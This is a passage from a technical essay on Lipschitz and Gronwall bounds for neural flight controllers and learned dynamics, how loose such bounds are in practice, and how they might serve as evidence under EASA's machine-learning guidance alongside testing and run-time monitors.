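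Limiting the policy's Lipschitz constant worked much less well. On nine tasks with small datasets, the offline algorithm TD3+BC averaged 14.7 both with and without LipsNet, a network design that restricts the constant. Cheng and colleagues' method averaged 45.8, though in this comparison it also changed how the algorithm estimates future rewards. None of these experiments tests the bound, since they measure scores and changes in the action, not the distance from the expert's trajectory.

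### Learned dynamics over long rollouts

Learned models of a plant have a similar problem. A neural differential equation uses a network F_θ for the right-hand side, and a standard solver integrates it. The difference between F_θ and the true F acts as a disturbance, so the Gronwall bound applies to the trajectory error, with L now the Lipschitz constant of F_θ. Training on long simulated runs (rollouts) keeps the model stable but requires differentiating through every solver step.

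In *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations*, Janvier, Salomon and Meunier (2026) train on very short rollouts and add a penalty on the difference between the Jacobians of F_θ and F. If the true equations are known, they compare the Jacobians in random directions. Otherwise, they estimate the difference from recorded data, but only along the trajectory. The table gives the squared error over long test runs.

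| System | Short rollouts | Longer rollouts | Short, random directions | Short, along the trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two orbiting bodies | 4.9 × 10^15 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 264 |
| Rotating rigid body | 14,100 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Flame front (chaotic) | 4.8 × 10^14 | 2.9 | 850,000 | 3.6 |

The errors in the first column do grow, but the growth comes from the learned model, since neighbouring orbits of the true two-body system drift apart only in proportion to time. In all three systems, the model trained on short rollouts had a smaller error in F_θ than the one trained on longer rollouts. Its Jacobian error was larger, which suggests that the derivatives are the cause.

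For the orbits, comparing all directions worked far better than comparing only the direction of travel, as the two-plant example would suggest. For the flame front, comparing only the direction of travel worked better, which Janvier and colleagues attribute to the true Jacobian being so large that the penalty was hard to tune. The method that uses only recorded data delayed the divergence of the orbits from under 4,000 steps to about 7,000 but did not prevent it, and some of its rigid-body trajectories collapsed.

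A smaller Lipschitz constant can't explain the improvement. If the two Jacobians differ by at most η everywhere, the Lipschitz constants of F_θ and F also differ by at most η, so a good copy has nearly the same constant as the original. For the orbits, that constant is at least 16 near the point of closest approach, even for the roundest orbit in the training range. Over the 100-second test, Gronwall's inequality would allow errors to grow by a factor of e^1600 even for a perfect copy.

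Janvier and Meunier (2026), in *Unrolled gradients in disguise*, offer a better explanation by expanding two solver steps of length h. From the same starting state x, the true and learned trajectories then differ by approximately

2h(F − F_θ) + h²(J_F·F − J_θ·F_θ),

where J_F and J_θ are the two Jacobians and every term is evaluated at x. The product J_F·F is the acceleration of the true trajectory. Fitting F alone reduces the first term but ignores the second, while a rollout of two steps trains both. Matching accelerations directly therefore imitates a longer rollout without differentiating through the solver.

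They also tested a penalty on the norm of the learned Jacobian alone, which lowers L in the Gronwall bound without comparing the model with the true system. On the rigid body, this penalty did worst of all the regularisation methods, and matching accelerations did best, better even than training on longer rollouts. On the flame front, the norm penalty helped, but matching Jacobians from recorded data helped more. If the true motion is a pure rotation, like that of the rescaled oscillator, reducing the norm only slows the learned rotation.

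### Certified and observed deviation for a racing drone

*Factored Diffusion Policies* (Mitra, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to compare such a bound with measurements. Its controller flies a simulated drone through gates. A diffusion model generates the planned path by starting from random noise and removing the noise in 50 steps, and a conventional controller tracks that path. Each task combines two factors, a track and a gate size.

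The network's output at each denoising step is a direction in which to change the plan, called the score. Mitra and colleagues approximate it as a general score plus one correction per factor. Their certificate limits the error in the score to

2√(GM) + 3η + L₁δ₁ + L₂δ₂.

G and M limit how strongly the two factors interact, η is the network's error on the training tasks, and each L_i·δ_i is a factor's Lipschitz constant times the change in that factor. A conventional bound would use one constant L for both factors, giving L·√(δ₁² + δ₂²).

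Splitting the Lipschitz constant by factor helps when only an insensitive factor changes, because the other factor's constant drops out. It can also loosen the bound. If both constants are 1, both changes are 1 and their effects are at right angles, the split terms sum to 2, while a joint constant of 1 gives 1.41. The sum also includes the interaction term and counts the network error three times instead of once. In flight, the composed score passed 98 of 104 gates, while the same network passed 101 when given both factors together.

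Most of the slack comes from the next stage, which bounds how much an error in the score changes the finished plan. For one task, the measured amplification is about 0.3. The Gronwall constant is about 840,000, or about 2.8 million times the measured value. A constant based on the state-transition matrix along the actual denoising path is about 4.0, or about 13 times the measured value, but it is valid only to first order, so it isn't a sound bound.

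On average over the training tasks, the plan changed by 0.095 metres. Propagating the measured score errors through the linearised steps predicted a change of 0.56 metres, and the path-based bound was 0.94 metres. Misaligned directions therefore account for a factor of only 1.7 in the gap between the bound and the actual change. No linearisation along the path can capture the remaining factor of 5.9, which comes from the nonlinear part of the model pulling plans back towards those the model has learned.

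The certified distance from the intended flight path ranged from 2.5 to 17 metres, but the gates extend only 0.3 to 1 metre either side of their centres, so the method certified none of the 20 tasks. Mitra and colleagues had already reduced these distances about tenfold by using the largest score error along each denoising path instead of the largest error anywhere. With the Gronwall constant, the same formula would give more than 700 kilometres for the task above. The formula also uses assumed values for how well the drone tracks its plan.

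The certified distances are too large to be useful. Replacing the bound on amplification with its measured value gave 0.59 metres, which would fit through the two larger gate sizes. But that distance is too small to be safe, because the flights with the composed score and those with both factors together differed by up to 2.37 metres, four times as much.

### Separating growth from slack

A large bound can mean either that the loop is unstable or that the bound is loose. Searching for large deviations can help determine which. The state-transition matrix gives the direction in which a small deviation grows most, and a simulation started slightly off in that direction measures the actual growth. Gradient ascent can then be used to search for worse cases. The starting deviation has to be small enough that it doesn't grow to reach the edge of the occupied region before the run ends.

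Taking logarithms divides the bound into two parts:

ln(bound) = ln(growth found) + ln(tightness ratio).

In the two-plant example with d = 1.5 and an imitator that ignores x₂, bounding the plant and the controller separately gives a growth factor of 1.81 + 0.75 = 2.56 per step, or 1.5 × 10^8 over twenty steps. The true growth is about 3,700, so the bound is 40,000 times too large. In natural logarithms, slack accounts for 10.6 of the bound's 18.8. Removing all of it would still leave deviations growing 3,700-fold, so the imitator would need better data or a different kind of policy. For the drone's denoising process, the growth found is below 1, so the Gronwall constant is entirely slack.

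The search has to include disturbances in x₂. If a test disturbs only x₁, which varies in the demonstrations, the deviation disappears after one step and the loop looks stable, whereas disturbing x₂ exposes the growth immediately. The search also needs an accurate plant model. An imitator with v = 1 halves deviations in x₂ at every step if d is −1.5, but multiplies them by 2.5 if d is 1.5. A simulator built from the demonstrations alone could have either value of d.

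## Aviation certification and the use of loose bounds

Aviation authorities expect the applicant to show that a system is safe. A bound can be a million times too large and still be sound, but a bound that loose may not establish whether the system is safe.

### Safe, unsafe or undecided

Model checking, a standard way to verify programs with finitely many states, explores every possible execution. Manganaris and colleagues explain that it either confirms that all executions meet the specification or produces one that violates it. A neural control loop has infinitely many states, so a verifier computes a set that encloses all the reachable ones. This makes a third outcome possible:

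- The check proves the loop safe if the enclosure doesn't touch the unsafe set.
- The check proves the loop unsafe if it finds a counterexample, meaning an actual trajectory of the model that enters the unsafe set.
- The check is undecided if the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set but no counterexample has turned up.

Suppose a drone's planned path passes 0.5 metres from a wall. Its starting position is uncertain by 0.01 metres, and actual deviations from the path grow at a rate of 0.2 per second. After five seconds the drone is still within 0.027 metres of its path. If the verifier has only a Lipschitz constant of 2 per second, the Gronwall bound allows a deviation of 220 metres. The resulting enclosure extends far beyond the wall, but the drone can't reach that part of it, so the overlap isn't evidence of a collision.

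A loose bound can leave a safe control loop undecided, but it can't cause the loop to be judged unsafe, because that requires a real trajectory that enters the unsafe set. Under Fan and Mitra's rule, a tube segment entirely inside the unsafe set proves a violation, because the tube contains the simulated trajectory. A wider tube is less likely to fit inside the unsafe set, so a loose bound can also delay proof of a violation. Running out of time or memory also leaves a check undecided.

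If a check finds a counterexample, engineers have to change the controller or restrict its use. They have more options when the check is undecided, since they can refine the bound, shrink the set of initial states or look for other evidence. Until a check succeeds, the applicant has no proof to submit, even if the loop is safe.

### How long a bound remains useful

Let m be the margin, meaning the smallest distance between the simulated trajectory and the unsafe set. If the initial uncertainty is r and the certified growth rate is λ > 0, the bound proves safety for as long as r·e^(λt) stays below m. Solving for t gives the certifiable time:

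t = ln(m/r)/λ.

For the drone, m/r = 50 and ln 50 ≈ 3.9. Dividing 3.9 by the rate gives a certified time of about 2 seconds at a rate of 2 per second and about 20 seconds at 0.2 per second.

Better measurements help much less than a better rate, because r appears only inside the logarithm. Certifying 20 seconds at a rate of 2 would require knowing the drone's starting position to within about 2 × 10^−18 metres, less than a hundredth of the radius of a proton.

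The table shows how other changes affect the certifiable time.

| Case | Rate 2 per second | Rate 0.2 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Margin 0.5 m, uncertainty 0.01 m | 1.96 s | 19.6 s |
| Uncertainty halved, or margin doubled | 2.30 s | 23.0 s |
| Bound multiplied by 3 to allow for transient growth | 1.41 s | 14.1 s |
| Disturbance of up to 0.02 m/s added | 1.62 s | 8.5 s |

The last row uses the disturbance term in Gronwall's inequality, which changes the formula to

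t = ln((m + δ/λ)/(r + δ/λ))/λ,

where δ is the largest disturbance. The disturbance costs 17% of the certifiable time at the high rate and 57% at the low one. Once the growth rate is tight, errors in the model can matter more than further improvements to the rate.

A bound with a positive growth rate cannot certify a flight of several hours from a single initial measurement. Loops that don't contract need fresh measurements to reset the uncertainty. A contracting loop can be certified for a flight of any length. At a rate of −0.2, for example, the same disturbance never pushes the drone more than 0.1 metres from its path.

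### What EASA's guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper is non-binding guidance that sets objectives for applicants and describes the evidence EASA expects to accept for each. It covers AI that assists a person (Level 1) and AI that acts automatically under human oversight (Level 2). Level 2 would probably include a neural flight controller supervised by a pilot.

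The concept paper uses "stability" differently from control engineers, who call a loop stable when it returns to its equilibrium. In the paper, a trained model's stability describes how its output responds to small fluctuations in its input, such as sensor noise. Robustness describes how the model behaves in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog for a camera.

| Objective | What the applicant should verify | Evidence that EASA anticipates |
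|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Stability of the learning algorithm | Analysis of changes in the training data, random initialisation and similar sources of variation |
| LM-12 | Stability of the trained model throughout its operating domain | Verification cases with input fluctuations, including edge and corner cases |
| LM-13 | Robustness of the trained model | Tests inside and outside the domain, adversarial tests and possibly formal methods |
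| IMP-06 | That conversion for use on the aircraft preserves the model's properties | Specific verification methods, such as formal methods |
| IMP-09, IMP-10 | Stability and robustness of the converted model | Verification cases and tests |

None of these objectives mentions Lipschitz constants, but the applicant chooses the stability metric and its acceptable level, so a certified constant could serve as evidence for LM-12. Suppose a controller moves the elevator by at most 3 degrees per degree of change in measured pitch. Sensor noise of 0.1 degrees then can't change its command by more than 0.3 degrees anywhere in the region the proof covers. Individual test cases can't establish this for every state.

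Such a bound provides little information about how the loop behaves. In the earlier plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u, a controller with a Lipschitz constant of 0.4 barely reacts to sensor noise, but it is too weak to stop the states from moving apart. EASA's guidance also calls for testing the model against its requirements after it is integrated with the sensors and the rest of its subsystem.

EASA calls formal methods for robustness "promising" but, given the state of research in 2024, apparently limited to local evaluations, which prove something about a neighbourhood of one input. Covering the whole domain with such neighbourhoods is infeasible for a network that reads camera images. Controllers often have far fewer inputs, and researchers have since verified control loops with up to six state variables over whole sets of initial states. EASA's caution therefore applies less to small controllers,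 although the computation needed for a proof still rises steeply with the number of variables.

The paper also suggests using formal tools to find counterexamples. Mixed-integer optimisation can search for an input that makes the model fail, and developers can add that input to the training data. This use doesn't require a tight bound, since a failing input is useful even if the search can't prove there are no others.

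EASA expects IMP-06 to require specific verification methods, such as formal methods. Converting a network to fixed-point arithmetic, for example, slightly changes its output. If a formal method proves that the change never exceeds some bound ē, the conversion error can be treated like the imitation error of a network that imitates a predictive controller. The original proof still holds if it already allows for an error of that size.

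Under LM-16, the applicant should evaluate performance for all pairs of operating parameters but check stability over the whole domain. With twelve parameters and ten ranges for each, there are 6,600 combinations of two ranges but a trillion combinations of all twelve. Testing pairs is much easier, but it can miss a failure that depends on three parameters at once. The main advantage of a sound bound here is that it covers every combination inside its region.

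### The rules and standards in December 2026

EASA has begun to turn this guidance into regulation. The terms of reference for the rulemaking task, RMT.0742, are based on Issue 2. EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Article 15 of the Act requires such systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

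According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers data-driven systems, including those that use supervised and unsupervised learning. A network that copies model predictive control learns from labelled examples, so it uses supervised learning. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

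Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to them and that the second proposal was still to come. The systems shown at EASA's conference that month were mostly designed to assist people. One finalist in EASA's AI competition helps crews compare options, and its developer stresses that the pilot makes the decision.

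In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists robustness testing and performance monitoring among the elements of AI assurance. EASA asks how applicants verify robustness, but the paper mentions neither formal methods nor Lipschitz bounds. EASA also says the amount of evidence should be proportionate to the risk.

Guidance for controllers trained by reinforcement learning is at an earlier stage. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 automation, where a person may be remote or absent. The comment period closed on 12 August.

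The aviation industry is writing its own standard for machine learning, which the European standards body EUROCAE calls ED-324 and its American partner, SAE International, calls ARP6983. The draft went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, a joint presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target. In early December 2026, the standard was still a draft, with a new target of 31 December, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

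One published standard does concentrate on formal methods. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), *Methodology for the use of formal methods*, is part of a series on the robustness of neural networks. It applies to neural networks in general, not specifically to aircraft. There is some overlap between the people working on AI standards and those working on aviation. Numalis, a French company that develops formal methods for AI and edits an ISO/IEC standard on AI robustness, is listed as a partner in slides from EASA's MLEAP research project.

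### What a bound can support in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A bound can support one step of that argument if the assumptions of its proof hold.

The most basic assumption is that the model's equations match the real drone. If they don't, the proof applies only if it includes the difference as a disturbance. In the example above, an allowance of 0.02 metres per second more than halved the longer certifiable time. Somebody also has to show, using flight data or a validated simulator, that 0.02 is enough.

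A proof can allow for sensor noise in the same way if the noise is bounded. An error of size e in the measured state changes the controller's output by at most L_π·e. But if a pitch sensor freezes, its error can grow for as long as the aircraft keeps turning. The controller then no longer responds to pitch, so the proof for the original closed loop doesn't apply.

A local Lipschitz constant may be too small outside the region it was computed for. A proof for speeds between 20 and 40 metres per second does not cover 45, which the aircraft could reach in a gust. The safety case therefore needs either a proof that the state stays in the region or a way to detect when it has left.

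The norm determines what the final number means. In the linear example, the metric that scaled x₂ by 4 measures a deviation as the length of (x₁, 4x₂), so a limit of 0.5 allows x₁ to deviate by up to 0.5 but x₂ by only 0.125. A norm that combines metres with metres per second also depends on the units, so the applicant has to convert the result into physical distances before comparing it with a safety margin.

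An authority also has to trust the program that computed the bound. Under EASA's approach, an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified. The same reasoning favours bounds that are easy to check. A semidefinite program may take minutes to find the weights it assigns to a network's neurons, but a separate program can check them with one eigenvalue calculation. A mixed-integer search that finds no violation usually doesn't produce a comparably short record to check.

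A Lipschitz constant estimated from samples counts as test evidence, even when multiplied by a safety factor, because checking pairs of inputs cannot prove that a claimed limit holds, though a single pair can show that it is too low.

### The case for proof

Zenati and Aouf (2026) argue in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* that aerospace needs rigorous worst-case guarantees for controllers that are already trained. Their method compares the control loop containing the neural network with a trusted reference loop and bounds the difference between their outputs. If the reference output always stays at least 0.5 metres from danger and the difference never exceeds 0.3 metres, the neural network's loop is safe.

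The method answers part of the objection that proofs ignore modelling error. It covers unmodelled dynamics, time delays and uncertain components by replacing each one with an inequality that its input p and output q must satisfy. For a component whose output always lies between αp and βp, the inequality is

(q − αp)(βp − q) ≥ 0.

With α = 0.95 and β = 1.05, the inequality describes an actuator whose strength may be off by up to 5%. LipSDP uses the same inequality for each neuron, with α = 0, β = 1, and p and q replaced by their changes. The proof then holds for every component that satisfies the inequality, which makes the result more conservative because some of those components may behave worse than any real actuator.

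Zenati and Aouf bound both the total squared deviation over time and the largest deviation at any instant. The largest deviation matters more for avoiding an obstacle, since a brief deviation can cause a collision even if the total is small. Their bounds cover both the transient phase and the eventual return to equilibrium. They apply the method to a robot arm and a simulated lander in atmospheric descent, without changing the trained network.

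The best argument for accepting a loose proof is that aviation requires failure rates too low to show practically by sampling. EASA's guidance for large aeroplanes, AMC 25.1309, puts the acceptable average probability of a catastrophic failure at around one in a billion per flight hour or less. By the sampling formula used for DryVR, showing this with 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion independent flight hours without a failure, or about 525,000 years of flying. A proof covers rare states as well as common ones, and if a loose bound still fits within the margin, its conservatism does not weaken the safety argument.

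### The case for statistical evidence

However, many loose bounds don't fit within the margin. The racing drone's certificates proved nothing about any of its 20 tasks, and two of the networks that imitate predictive control failed their Lipschitz test even though they followed the original controller almost perfectly. An authority that accepted only these proofs would reject such controllers for reasons unrelated to their behaviour.

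EASA's guidance meets the same problem with generalisation bounds, which limit the difference between a model's average error on the training data and its expected error in operation. The classical bound depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of data points that models of the chosen type can label in every possible way. With N training examples, it limits the gap, with probability 1 − δ, to

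√((d·ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ))/N).

For d = 10,000, a million examples and δ = 1%, this gives a bound of 0.23, which is too large to be useful if errors range from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA notes that such bounds are often too large for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of training data, and suggests using bounds from a separate test set in the meantime. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 independent test examples are enough to estimate the expected error to within 0.01 with 99% confidence.

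The difference arises because the classical bound has to hold for every model that training could have selected, while the test set measures only the one it did select. Much of the slack in a Gronwall bound has the same cause, since the bound has to hold for every system with the same Lipschitz constant and not just the loop being simulated.

The best argument for tests is that they can include real hardware, real sensors and the true plant, which a proof represents only through assumptions. Falsification makes tests more informative by concentrating them on difficult cases, and Manganaris and colleagues describe it as effective at finding bugs.

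A small average error doesn't limit the error at a particular state, and a feedback loop can amplify one large error. Test examples also have to be independent and come from the conditions the aircraft will meet. Successive states of one flight are strongly correlated, so a thousand measurements from a single flight are much weaker evidence than a thousand measurements from separate flights.

Simulation can supply the missing flight hours. A thousand processors, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would get through 4.6 billion hours in about 190 days. But this would measure the controller's failure rate in the simulator, under an assumed distribution of weather and faults. At one failure per billion hours, even a small error in how often the simulator produces rare conditions could change that rate.

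### Run-time monitors and backup controllers

A run-time monitor checks the aircraft continuously and passes control to a simpler, verified controller before the neural controller can cause an accident, so the applicant doesn't have to predict the whole flight. Engineers often call this a Simplex architecture. The strongest argument for this design is that the applicant needs less evidence about the network, although they still have to certify the monitor and the backup controller.

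EASA's guidance treats checking whether the system remains within its operating domain as an important objective, because the rest of the assurance work applies only inside that domain. A monitor that performs this check can also detect when the aircraft is about to leave the region where the Lipschitz constant, and therefore the proof based on it, holds.

A loose bound works much better over the monitor's short horizon. Suppose a monitor measures the drone's position to within 0.01 metres every 0.1 seconds, and the backup needs another 0.5 seconds to take effect, so the bound has to cover only 0.6 seconds. The possible deviation is 0.033 metres at a rate of 2, compared with 0.011 metres at the true rate of 0.2. The excess of about 2 centimetres is small next to a margin of 0.5 metres, and it doesn't compound through the flight because each new measurement resets the uncertainty.

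The backup must be able to recover from every state in which it could take over. That may be easy for a ground robot that can stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying. The monitor also needs reliable measurements. If it shares a sensor with the neural controller, one fault can give both of them wrong readings.

The looseness becomes a problem again if the backup is slow. If a pilot needs five seconds to take over, the bound with a rate of 2 allows a deviation of 220 metres in that time. The monitor would hand over control on every pass near the wall, although the real deviation would be less than 3 centimetres. Frequent false alarms could lead pilots to distrust the monitor or switch it off. EASA warns that human oversight requires more than placing a person "in the loop", and asks authorities to check that the expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.
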